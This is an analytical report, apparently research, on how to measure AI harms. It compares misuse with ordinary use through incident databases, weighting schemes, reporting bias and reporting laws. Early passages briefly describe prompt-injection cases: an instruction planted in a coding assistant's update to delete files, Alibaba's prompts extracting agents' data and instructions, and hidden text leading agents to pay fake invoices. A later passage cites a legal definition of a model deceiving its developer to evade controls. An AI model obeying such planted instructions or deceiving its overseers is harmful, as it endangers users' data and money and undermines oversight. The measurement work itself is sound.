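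These cases confirm that people are trying to attack AI systems, but attempts don't always cause harm. An earlier attempt came close to causing large-scale damage. In July 2025, an intruder slipped an instruction into an update of Amazon's coding assistant that told it to delete users' files. Amazon distributed the update but said a syntax error had kept the instruction from running. The clearest case with identifiable victims is still the takeover of Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant.

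The sender isn't always a criminal, either. In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The prompts, which were part of the company's measures against abuse, manipulated other people's AI systems. That makes the method an attack, but someone classifying incidents by their stated purpose would not call Alibaba an attacker.

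### Easier routes or unnoticed attacks

The low count could mean that attackers have easier ways to get what they want. A fraudster can clone a voice for a few dollars and call a hundred families, whereas fooling a bank's fraud detector takes skill and may bring in nothing. The phishing data support this explanation for the older classifiers, and the web scans support it for agents up to early 2026. In both, researchers looked at attempts directly and found mostly crude tricks or pranks.

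It could also mean that victims seldom notice such attacks or make them public. If an agent pays a fake invoice because of text its owner can't see, the owner may think the agent made a mistake. The event might then be recorded in a database as an AI failure, and harm done by an attacker would be counted as harm from ordinary use. A company that does discover the manipulation has good reason to fix the problem quietly. The web scans can't rule this out, because they miss private email, internal documents and any instruction with unfamiliar wording.

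The low count of attacks on AI systems up to early 2026 is probably mostly because attackers had easier ways to get what they wanted. That explanation is weaker for the months since then, because it depends on what an attacker can gain from the AI system. An image classifier had little worth stealing, but an agent that can read a company's email and pay its bills might be an easier target than the company's financial controller.

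Better victim reports would help settle the question. Crime agencies could ask whether an AI agent had made or prepared a disputed payment, then examine the messages the agent had read. If they checked several thousand invoice frauds and hardly ever found a manipulated agent, the first explanation would look right. If they often found hidden instructions that the victims had missed, a good deal of the harm would have gone unnoticed.

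Logs from deployed agents would be better still, because they include attacks that nobody reported. Suppose a provider examined a random sample of 1 million sessions and found no successful manipulation. By the rule of three, the true rate would probably be below 3 per million. If customers ran 1 billion sessions a month, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 3,000 successful attacks a month.

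The provider would also need to know how many attacks its reviewers miss. It could plant harmless instructions in text that its own test agents read, and mix the resulting logs into the sample. If the reviewers caught 10 of 100 cases where an agent obeyed the planted instructions, the limit would rise to about 30 per million. Even that limit would be too low if real attackers hid their instructions better than the provider did.

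## Whether to count incidents, deaths, money or people

An incident count gives a fatal crash the same weight as a fake advertisement that cost one person $50. Counting deaths, money or people instead can change whether attackers or ordinary use appears to cause more harm, even when everyone agrees on what caused each event.

### The weighted share

Give each event *i* a weight *w*ᵢ. The attackers' weighted share is the sum of the weights of the events they caused, divided by the sum of all the weights:

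share = Σ *w*ᵢ (events caused by attackers) ÷ Σ *w*ᵢ (all events).

If every weight is 1, the formula gives the attackers' share of incidents. If the weights are deaths, money lost or people affected, it gives the attackers' share of those. The five events in this table are made up.

| Event | Cause | Deaths | Money lost | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gang clones relatives' voices to ask for money | Attackers | 0 | $2 million | 480 |
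| Fake celebrity videos sell worthless investments | Attackers | 0 | $30 million | 3,000 |
| Pupils trick a general image tool into making fake nudes of classmates | Attackers | 0 | $0 | 20 |
| A car with driver assistance hits a lorry | Ordinary use | 2 | $1 million | 4 |
| A benefits algorithm wrongly cuts payments | Ordinary use | 0 | $7 million | 40,000 |
| Attackers' share | 60% of events | 0% | 80% | 8% |

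Attackers cause more incidents and greater financial losses, while ordinary use causes more deaths and harms more people. Fake nudes make up a fifth of all incidents but add nothing to the count of deaths or financial losses.

If editors listed the celebrity videos as ten campaigns, attackers would account for 12 of 14 incidents, or 86 per cent. The other three shares would stay the same.

### What the real figures allow

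Real records rarely permit this calculation. The next table brings together the best available figures for each unit.

| Unit | Attackers | Ordinary use | Attackers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the three pooled databases | 43% under malicious actors, including some harm by design | No exact figure; the other six domains hold 57% | About 43% |
| Incidents with severe harm | No figure | No figure | No figure |
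| Deaths | No figure | No total; 6 in early driver-assistance crash reports, and at least 20 chatbot users whose deaths families or police link to chatbots | No figure |
| Money | $893 million in AI-related complaints to the FBI in 2025 | No total; A$1.76 billion in unlawful Robodebt claims over several years | No figure |
| People affected | 22,364 AI-related complaints to the FBI in 2025 | No total; about 433,000 people in Robodebt | No figure |
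| Lawsuits | No figure | No figure | No figure |

Only the incident row can be used to calculate a share. In the other rows, the figures for attackers and ordinary use come from different countries and years, so a share calculated from them would be meaningless.

Some rows still suggest which side causes more harm. Most of the known civilian deaths are of chatbot users and people in crashes, which points to ordinary use, although nobody has subtracted the deaths that the same systems prevented. In war, drones that use AI to find their targets may well have killed more people than all of these cases combined, but those deaths would count as harm by design. Attackers seem to cause the larger financial losses. By the lowest estimate, Americans lost $1.4 billion to AI-related scams in 2025. That is more than Robodebt, which barely qualifies as AI, unlawfully claimed over its whole life.

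Counting the people affected could put either attackers or ordinary use ahead. Robodebt's victims far outnumber the FBI's AI-related complaints, but Gallup's survey implies that AI scams may reach more than a million Americans a year. The count also depends on what "affected" means. A fake video may expose a million people to a scam and cost fifty of them money. The MIT AI Risk Initiative therefore separates people harmed from people exposed to risk. It found that incidents exposing more than a million people increased dramatically in 2024, and that malicious actors caused a growing number of the incidents that harmed more than a thousand.

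### Severity scores

The MIT tracker also rates how bad each incident was. In Mylius's design, the language model scores every incident for each of ten kinds of harm: injury or death, disrupted infrastructure, damaged property, lost money, harm to the environment, hateful or malicious content, unequal treatment, breaches of people's rights, harm to democracy, and loss of privacy. It does the scoring in a separate step, from a structured list of the reported harms, because commentary in the news reports had led to wrong ratings.

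Each kind of harm has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The tracker rates only individual incidents, so it leaves out harm that builds up across many events, such as job losses.

These levels only rank harms by severity, so the level numbers are not reliable weights. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose attackers cause ten incidents at level 2 and ordinary use causes three at level 4. If the level number is the weight, attackers account for 20 of 32 points, or 63 per cent. If each level counts ten times as much as the one below, attackers account for 100 of 3,100 points, or 3 per cent.

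*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses the tracker's data and treats the levels as ranks rather than amounts. Its version of the data covers 1,498 incidents, 567 of them (38 per cent) classed under malicious actors. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) also based their measure of harm on ranked severity, to avoid needing precise numbers. Ranking is a sound way to compare patterns of harm, but ranks alone can't show what fraction of all harm attackers caused.

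A severity field can also measure something other than physical harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) weighted incidents involving automated vehicles by severity and found that 96 per cent were rated negligible or minor. Three were rated "substantial", with a weight of 10. Neither the 2016 death of a driver using Tesla's Autopilot nor Uber's fatal crash in 2018 was rated "severe", probably because the field reflects regulatory or social impact more than injury. Using it to measure physical harm would badly underweight deaths.

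People also disagree about severity more than about cause. In the ten-incident test by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the two experts' agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 would be perfect. Several language models' ratings were closer to the experts' final answers than the experts' ratings had been to each other. In earlier spot checks, Mylius found that about a fifth of incidents might have a rating one or two levels away from a human's. If each level counts ten times as much as the one below, a two-level error changes an incident's weight by a factor of 100.

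The tracker's charts can separate intentional from unintentional incidents among those that caused severe or catastrophic physical harm. The written findings of the MIT AI Risk Repository, the catalogue behind the tracker, give this breakdown only for incidents of all severities combined, about half of which were intentional. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also reports, without giving percentages, that over five years malicious actors became responsible for a significantly larger proportion of the incidents that caused moderate or severe harm of several kinds.

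That measure probably favours the misuse view. A sexual deepfake used for blackmail can score on money, privacy and malicious content at once, while a fatal crash may score only on physical harm. Counting only incidents with severe physical harm might well put ordinary use ahead.

### Lawsuits and insurance claims

Courts and insurers put prices on harm, but those prices may not settle how much weight each kind of harm should get. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Deepfakes and copyright suits feature most prominently, and companies that only deploy AI barely appear yet.

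Those two kinds of case have little to do with each other. Most harmful deepfakes are misuse or harm by design, while the big copyright suits concern how developers obtained their training material, which is neither an attack nor ordinary use. Adding the 713 and the 249 together could also count some incidents twice, because a lawsuit may concern an incident already on the list.

When harm is measured in money, a single case can dominate the total. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had accused it of pirating half a million books, according to S&P Global. That is 60 times the $25 million that fraudsters took with a fake video conference, and more than all the AI-related losses reported to the FBI that year. But the settlement, about $3,000 a book, reflects what a court might have awarded, and the authors' actual losses may have been much smaller.

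Counts of lawsuits differ even on which kind is most common. J.S. Held's *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026) lists 42 new AI suits from April to June, dominated by copyright and similar claims. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* describes a count of more than 700 American suits over generative AI from 2020 to 2025, of which 11.2 per cent concerned copyright and 11.9 per cent patents. The two counts probably use different definitions of an AI case.

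Lawsuits also tend to miss attackers. A victim of voice cloning usually can't sue a gang whose name and country are unknown, whereas a company can be found and has money. Court opinions also underrepresent some ordinary harm. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared incidents with American federal court opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance made up 15 per cent of the incidents, but similar topics made up under 5 per cent of the opinions. System safety failures, a quarter of the incidents, had no clear counterpart among the categories of court opinions.

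Insurance claims have similar gaps. Allianz Commercial's *Reported AI losses understate the true risk* (2026) divides AI losses into four types.

| Type of loss | What happens | Closest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The system's own wrong output or action does the damage | Mostly ordinary use |
| AI-related | AI matters, but the loss comes from business, legal or similar problems, such as exaggerated claims about AI | Mixed |
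| AI-accelerated | AI helps someone commit fraud, a cyberattack or another malicious act | Attackers |
| AI-dependency | Something else goes wrong, and reliance on AI makes the loss longer or costlier | Mixed |

The insurer doesn't say how much money was lost to each type. The large claims it describes concern allegedly defective AI safety systems in vehicles and shareholders' complaints over executives' statements about AI. Together, such cases could cost insurers around $100 million. Based on current claims data, AI would not be among commercial insurers' 20 largest causes of loss.

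That low ranking partly reflects how insurers file claims. If someone uses a fake voice to persuade an accountant to send money abroad, the company may claim under a crime or cyber policy that doesn't mention AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents lies in such "silent coverage", which they don't price or see. Insurance data therefore can't yet show whether attackers or ordinary use cost more. The claims most visibly about AI are likely to concern a company's own system or statements.

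### Airline deaths and the rising share of deliberate acts

Whichever unit is used, one cause's share of the total harm can rise even as the harm it does falls. Richards and colleagues note that commercial aviation has become much safer over the decades, partly because airlines learn from shared incident databases. Most of the improvement came from preventing accidents, so deliberate acts caused a larger share of the deaths in some years.

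In 1985, one of the worst years, roughly 2,000 people died on airliners. A bomb on an Air India flight killed 329 of them, and a few smaller attacks brought deliberate deaths to around 400, or a fifth of the total. In 2015 the airline association IATA counted 136 deaths in accidents. That count excluded the 374 people who died when a co-pilot flew a Germanwings jet into the Alps and a suspected bomb destroyed a Russian airliner over Sinai. With them included, deliberate acts caused 73 per cent of the year's 510 deaths.

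The share of deaths from deliberate acts more than tripled, although slightly fewer people died in them. Airlines carried about four times as many passengers in 2015, so a passenger's chance of dying in such an act fell by roughly three-quarters. Both years were unusual, and the share varies widely when deaths are few. In 2017 there were no fatal accidents on commercial passenger jets.

Something similar could happen with AI. If driver assistance became so safe that it hardly ever killed anyone, attackers' share of AI deaths would rise even if they killed no more people than before. This doesn't explain the recent rise in attackers' share of AI incidents, though, because the number of incidents they cause has risen too.

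### Whether dignity and death belong on one scale

Ranking causes by their total harm requires deciding how many stolen dollars or false arrests are as bad as a death. Supporters of a single scale point out that governments already make such comparisons. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when it assesses safety rules. Health economists count a year lived with blindness or depression as the loss of a fraction of a healthy year, based on surveys of how people compare conditions. Public bodies also sometimes compensate people for lost dignity, as Detroit did when it paid Robert Williams $300,000 after his wrongful arrest.

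Supporters also argue that nobody can avoid choosing weights. A city with one budget for preventing fraud and wrongful arrests has to decide how much to spend on each, and stating its weights lets critics dispute them. Simply counting incidents in effect treats a death and a fake advertisement as equally bad.

Opponents reply that a payment doesn't measure harm. Detroit's settlement with Williams depended on the city's legal position as well as on what 30 hours in custody did to him, and paying compensation doesn't give police a right to arrest innocent people. Political harm is even harder to price. If a faked recording changes the result of an election, the loss falls on everyone who relied on a fair vote, including people who never heard the recording. Allmendinger and colleagues put harms that exist only in aggregate into a separate "systemic" layer.

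Existing severity scales give opponents some support. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* adapted its severity scale from the same sources as the MIT tracker. The scale's second level, "minor", includes severe injuries without loss of life, financial losses of $10,000 to $1 million, and election interference. Few people would accept that a $10,000 loss and interference in an election are equally serious. Mylius explicitly does not claim that levels are equivalent across kinds of harm, but the tracker lets users sort incidents by their highest rating in any category, which encourages them to compare levels across kinds of harm.

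The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for whether two things lack a common scale. Suppose someone can't say whether a wrongful arrest is worse than losing $50,000. If the two were equally bad, losing $51,000 would have to be worse than the arrest. Many people still couldn't say which was worse, which suggests the two were never equal. A supporter of weights can answer that people are just unsure of the dollar equivalent, and that a range, say from $20,000 to $500,000, would capture their uncertainty. This answer works tolerably for an arrest but is much less convincing for harm to an election, because people disagree about what that harm consists of.

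CSET distinguishes tangible harm, such as injury or lost money, from intangible harm, which has no directly observable effect, and notes that data on tangible harm are more consistent and less noisy. Anyone who builds a single scale will also find it much easier to count deaths and dollars than other harms, and may give those other harms a weight of zero by default.

The most defensible approach is to report each unit separately and, if a decision requires a single ranking, to state the weight at which the ranking would flip. In the made-up example, attackers cost $24 million more than ordinary use, and ordinary use killed two more people. On those two units alone, ordinary use did more harm only if a death counts for more than $12 million. At the Department of Transportation's value for a death, ordinary use did slightly more harm. Even a modest weight on what happened to the 20 pupils would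 reverse that, unless the distress of the 40,000 people whose benefits were cut was also counted.

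## How missing reports distort the shares

Choosing a different unit changes how much each recorded event counts, but it can't add events that nobody recorded. Those missing events distort the shares if their mix of causes differs from that of the recorded ones. It probably does, because a fake video of a celebrity and a wrongly refused loan reach the public in very different ways.

### Where events drop out

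Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the people who run the database have to learn of the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition.

The losses at each filter multiply. If half the events of one kind get through each of the six filters, only 1.6 per cent reach the database. If 70 per cent of another kind get through each filter, 12 per cent reach it. A modest difference at every filter therefore makes the second kind more than seven times as likely to be recorded.

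| Step | Misuse | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| The victim notices | Missing money is obvious, but the subject of a fake nude may never see it | A crash is obvious, but a rejected applicant can't see how the system treated others |
| The victim knows AI was involved | A crude fake gives itself away, but a good cloned voice doesn't | People know they are using a chatbot, but not that software scored them in a back office |
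| The victim tells someone | Shame keeps many victims of fraud and sexual abuse silent | Many people accept a decision as final, and companies have reason to keep errors quiet |
| A journalist writes about it | Striking deepfakes and famous faces attract coverage, but routine scams don't | Deaths and shocking chatbot replies attract coverage, but slow harm doesn't |
| An editor files it | The role of AI is clear, though a long campaign may get only one entry | Harm without a date or an identifiable victim is hard to turn into an entry |

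In both columns, the chance that an event enters the record ranges from almost certain to almost zero. Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking reply from an American chatbot to be recorded easily if it goes viral and the company issues a public statement. Their example at the other extreme is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. Both harms come from ordinary use, so a single reporting probability for ordinary use is an average of very different probabilities.

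Companies that monitor their own systems would miss some incidents too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. Those incidents were technical faults in the company's own service, which a monitor is much more likely to detect than a customer's use of the output to rob someone.

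### Correcting a recorded share

If we knew how much likelier one kind of harm was to enter the record, we could correct the shares. Let *s* be the recorded share of misuse, *p*ₘ the reporting probability for misuse and *p*ₒ the one for ordinary harm. Dividing each recorded share by its reporting probability recovers the true proportions:

true share = (*s*/*p*ₘ) ÷ (*s*/*p*ₘ + (1 − *s*)/*p*ₒ).

Multiplying top and bottom by *p*ₘ, and writing *r* for *p*ₘ/*p*ₒ, gives

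true share = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*).

Here *r* is the probability that a case of misuse is recorded, divided by the probability that a case of ordinary harm is recorded. The table applies the formula to the 43 per cent in the pooled databases and the 57 per cent that the MIT AI Risk Initiative found for 2025.

| *r* | True share if 43% of records are misuse | True share if 57% are |
|---|---|---|
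| 10 | 7% | 12% |
| 3 | 20% | 31% |
| 1 | 43% | 57% |
| 1/3 | 69% | 80% |
| 1/10 | 88% | 93% |

In the pooled data, misuse would be the majority of all harmful events if *r* were below about 0.75. For 2025, the threshold is about 1.3. Both thresholds are close to 1, so we can't tell which cause is larger without knowing whether misuse is somewhat more or somewhat less likely to be recorded than ordinary harm.

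Nobody knows *r*, because the estimate depends on how many bad chatbot conversations led to injury, which nobody can check. Gallup's survey implies that roughly 1.8 million Americans lost money to AI scams in 2025. The MIT tracker holds 329 incidents of fraud and manipulation from all years and countries, so there are at most about 180 records per million victims. For chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues estimate 4 million bad conversations in the United States in 2025, and they found six individual cases in the AI Incident Database. That is 1.5 records per million conversations, which would make *r* about 120. But most bad replies probably injured nobody. If one conversation in a thousand did, there were 4,000 harmful events and 1,500 records per million events, so *r* would be about 0.12, a thousandth of the first estimate.

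The growth of misuse is much better established than its share in any one year. Expressed as odds (misuse divided by everything else), the recorded figure is *r* times the true one, where *r* is how many times more likely misuse is to be recorded than other harm. A constant *r* therefore cancels out when one year is compared with another. Misuse rose from about a fifth of recorded incidents in 2022 to 57 per cent in 2025, a roughly fivefold rise in its odds. Reporting alone could explain that increase only if *r* had also risen fivefold in three years. Even if growing press interest in deepfakes had doubled *r* from 1 to 2, the true share would still have risen from 20 per cent to about 40.

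### Bundles, duplicates and wrong labels

Some errors affect events that were recorded. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots and self-harm, and a language model estimated how many harmful conversations each entry represented. The estimates totaled two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, although 2025 had only 12 matching entries. Nearly all of the increase came from two of those entries, one based on OpenAI's statement about users with suicidal thoughts and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters designed to encourage various harms.

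Editors can't avoid such bundles. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, ask whether the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal is one incident or one for every family. Disinformation campaigns pose the same problem because journalists often merge many fakes into one story and leave out the details an editor would need to separate them. The database's partial solution is the "variant", which *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) defines as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known one. Variants keep a million similar chatbot errors from swamping the list, but as a result the incident count barely rises when a known error becomes more common.

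Duplicate reports have the opposite effect. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, worked with 3,805 reports that editors had linked by hand to 815 incidents, an average of nearly five reports each. In one incident, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline said 54 Amazon workers had received treatment, while another said 24 had gone to hospital. An editor can tell that both headlines describe the same incident, but a program that relies on matching numbers might not. Russo and colleagues instead compare the meaning of whole texts and give the editor a ranked list of likely matches.

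Duplicates distort the shares only if they are more common for one cause than for another. Of the 9,001 pooled incidents, 3,828 are malicious. If a quarter of those were duplicates and none of the others were, the malicious share would fall from 43 to 36 per cent.

Wrong labels probably matter less than missing reports. Suppose a classifier labels a fraction *a* of ordinary incidents as misuse and a fraction *b* of misuse incidents as ordinary. If it labels a share *s* of the records as misuse, the true misuse share of those records is (*s* − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*). With *s* at 43 per cent and both error rates at 5 per cent, the true share is 42 per cent, because the errors nearly cancel. If 10 per cent of ordinary incidents were labelled as misuse and no misuse incidents were labelled as ordinary, it would be 37 per cent.

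The language model that coded the pooled data agreed with a human at a kappa of 0.92 on 100 incidents, which means about six disagreements. The two people who coded incidents involving children reached only 0.67 on the main failure. Mengesha and colleagues found that their model differed from human assessors no more than the humans differed from one another, but they call this a sanity check because it covered so few cases. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced differences between annotators but never removed them, partly because annotators' personal and cultural experiences differ. Still, a plausible labelling error moves the share by a few percentage points, while a plausible *r* can move it by 20 or more.

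### What the overlap between databases can reveal

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, on overlapping lists of patients. If one list has *n*₁ entries, another has *n*₂, and *m* appear on both, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*.

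Suppose database A holds 1,000 incidents, database B holds 800, and 400 are in both. B contains 40 per cent of A's incidents, so it presumably contains about 40 per cent of all incidents. If 800 is 40 per cent of the total, the total is about 2,000. The two databases together hold 1,400, so about 600 are missing from both. A researcher could make this estimate separately for misuse and ordinary use and compare the totals.

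The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an event more likely to be on the other. AI incident databases don't meet that condition. Richards and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both rely mainly on news and trade media, and Mengesha and colleagues think the sources of the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor overlap substantially. Suppose that 10,000 incidents happened and newspapers covered 2,000 of them. If A included a random half of the covered incidents and B included a random 40 per cent, the overlap would again be 400 and the estimate again 2,000. That estimate would be correct for the incidents in the newspapers but would miss the other 8,000.

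Estimating the total from the overlap between two databases could badly undercount chatbot cases. For 2025, the OECD monitor yielded three individual American cases and the AI Incident Database yielded six. If all three were among the six, the estimated total for the year would be six, yet plaintiffs sued OpenAI on behalf of seven people on a single day that November.

A second list would be more useful if it didn't depend on journalists. It could come from hospital records, bank fraud files or complaints to a benefits ombudsman, though someone would need permission to match names or dates across the lists. These sources are also biased, since many victims of fraud tell neither a bank nor a reporter, but hospital records and news reports would at least miss different people.

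### The SORT framework

Mengesha and colleagues developed the SORT framework in 2026 to get useful answers from the flawed data available. The analyst must specify a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe, in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" For the chatbot study, the subject was conversations between American users and chatbots, and the opportunity was a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event was a reply that encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, and the timeframe was a calendar year.

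The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods. The best evidence is a direct count, such as crash filings, followed by estimates pieced together from partial sources, and then expert judgment. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or they can't agree, the analyst gives no estimate. Incident databases serve mainly as a lower limit on the true harm.

The result is one of four trends. Harm is "escalating" if exposure and harm per use are both rising, "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per use is falling, "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per use is rising, and "receding" if both are falling. The chatbot case came out as mitigating, but with a weight of only 58.6 per cent after the researchers allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in harm and 1.5 in exposure. Escalating received 9.8 per cent, and the remaining 31.6 per cent went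 to "unclassifiable".

SORT compares a kind of harm with itself over time, which removes the need to know the reporting probability. This suits a regulator who wants to know whether chatbots are getting safer, but it can't establish what share of all harm comes from attackers. It also works poorly for attacks, because their exposure is seldom known. As these methods spread, researchers may learn about harm from ordinary use much faster than about misuse.

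### What the law requires

Mandatory reports could make the record less dependent on the news. The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or welfare, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Sidhu and colleagues set out what counts as serious:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
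- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Providers don't have to report near misses. They generally have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but only 10 days for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*.

This duty formally began on 2 August 2026 but applies to almost nothing yet. Amendments in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Once the rules apply, some companies will report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority, under the amending law on EUR-Lex. These include providers that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model.

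Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk, already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The European Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Mengesha and colleagues point out that companies deploying these models have no matching duty, and that nobody has to combine the EU's various reports or make them public.

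California's SB 53 applies only to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

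Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if lives are at imminent risk. The public can't request these reports because the law exempts them from the California Public Records Act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an anonymized annual summary, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses the same definition of such an incident.

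Almost nothing in the existing databases would meet California's thresholds. Neither a voice-clone scam nor the suicide of one chatbot user would qualify. Nobody was injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so that event could qualify only under the fourth heading, and even that is debatable. The European rules are broader because they also cover deaths that a system caused indirectly. But a provider will hear about its own system's errors far more often than about a criminal's use of its output, so the European reports will probably overrepresent ordinary use. Someone who compares them with the news databases may wrongly conclude that misuse has declined.

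Several proposals would go further. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends adverse event reporting partly because it could help regulators discover new harms without specifying in advance what to look for. Sidhu and colleagues describe a CSET proposal to make all incidents and near misses reportable, whatever their severity. That would capture small harms that add up, but someone would have to read many more reports.

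Reporting forms matter as much as reporting thresholds. On the Commission's form, the person reporting describes what went wrong with the system and the likely cause, and leaves firm conclusions for a later report. The OECD's proposed form has specific categories, including intentional misuse, human error and overreliance on the system. Only the OECD's approach would reliably produce figures that can be divided between attackers and ordinary use. Some facts will be missing under any law, though, because logs may never have existed or may have been destroyed, as Paeth and colleagues warn.

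### Telecom outages as a model

European telecom operators already report the cause and size of their failures. They notify national regulators of significant outages, and the regulators send yearly summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In *Telecom Security Incidents 2024*, Naydenov, Carvalho and Taurins (2025) analyse 188 incidents and measure their size in user-hours, the number of affected users multiplied by the hours without service.

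| Cause, 2024 | Incidents | Share of incidents | User-hours lost | Share of user-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 113 | 60% | 548 million | 31% |
| Human errors | 35 | 19% | 402 million | 23% |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 13% | 605 million | 35% |
| Malicious actions | 15 | 8% | 184 million | 11% |

Malicious actions are the smallest cause by both measures. The largest losses from them came from arson, cut cables and cable theft rather than hacking. A count of "attacks on telecoms" would therefore be a poor measure of software security, just as a count of burnt robotaxis would be a poor measure of attacks on driving software.

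The shares of incidents hardly changed from 2023, when system failures made up 61 per cent and malicious actions 10 per cent. But the share of lost user-hours caused by system failures fell from 88 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2024. In 2021, according to ENISA, human errors caused 90 per cent of lost user-hours. A few huge outages determine each year's shares of lost hours, so even a complete record of AI harm would need many years of data before its shares by severity were meaningful.

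Mandatory reporting doesn't remove reporting bias either. Most countries have lowered their reporting thresholds in recent years, which makes the trend in telecom incidents hard to interpret. In ENISA's data for all sectors, malicious actions suddenly overtook malfunctions in 2025. In CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026), Otmar Lendl of Austria's computer emergency team suspects that new reporting rules contributed. In the Austrian data, malicious activity is much more common in voluntary reports than in mandatory ones. Lendl compares the change to hospitals finding that half of their emergency cases, instead of a small minority, came from violence. It would be a mistake to announce such a finding without checking whether the reporting rules had changed.

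An equivalent for AI would need a reporting threshold based on the harm, whatever its cause, and a standard list of causes that includes "unknown". It would also need a way to measure the size of each kind of harm, and regularly published totals. The hardest part would be deciding who reports. A telecom operator knows when its network is down, but the developer of a voice-cloning tool usually doesn't know when a customer has used it to defraud someone. Banks, police forces and hospitals would have to report too, and they would need a way to tell whether AI was involved.

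Surveys could then estimate *r*. Suppose researchers interviewed a large random sample and found 200 people harmed by misuse and 200 harmed by ordinary use. If 20 of the first group and 5 of the second appeared in the official record, *r* would be 4, and a recorded misuse share of 43 per cent would correspond to a true share of 16 per cent. Such a survey would still miss people who never learned that an algorithm had turned them down, or that the voice on the phone was cloned.

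## Whether safety research should follow the shares

Even a perfect record of AI harm would not settle what to do about it. A simple proposal is to match effort to the shares, so that if attackers cause 40 per cent of the harm, work against attackers gets 40 per cent of the money. Li and colleagues argue for something close to this. They cite the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, which recommends ranking risks by projected impact. They think the ranking should depend on how often a risk causes harm and who suffers from it. They accept some spending on existential risks, but point out that present harms are likely to continue and can build up into worse ones.

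### What developers and researchers list as risks

Experts' lists of risks don't match the recorded harm very well. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the risks named by developers and researchers with recorded incidents. For developers' views, they used model cards from Hugging Face, which describe models to potential users. Of 461,181 cards in July 2024, 64,116 had a section on risks, but about 85 per cent of those sections had no real content, mostly because the developer had left the template blank. The rest contained 37,401 mentions of a risk. For researchers' views, they used the 967 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which come from 43 published frameworks. For recorded harm, they used the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database in January 2025.

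| Kind of harm | Developers' model cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |
| Discrimination, toxic content and system failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |

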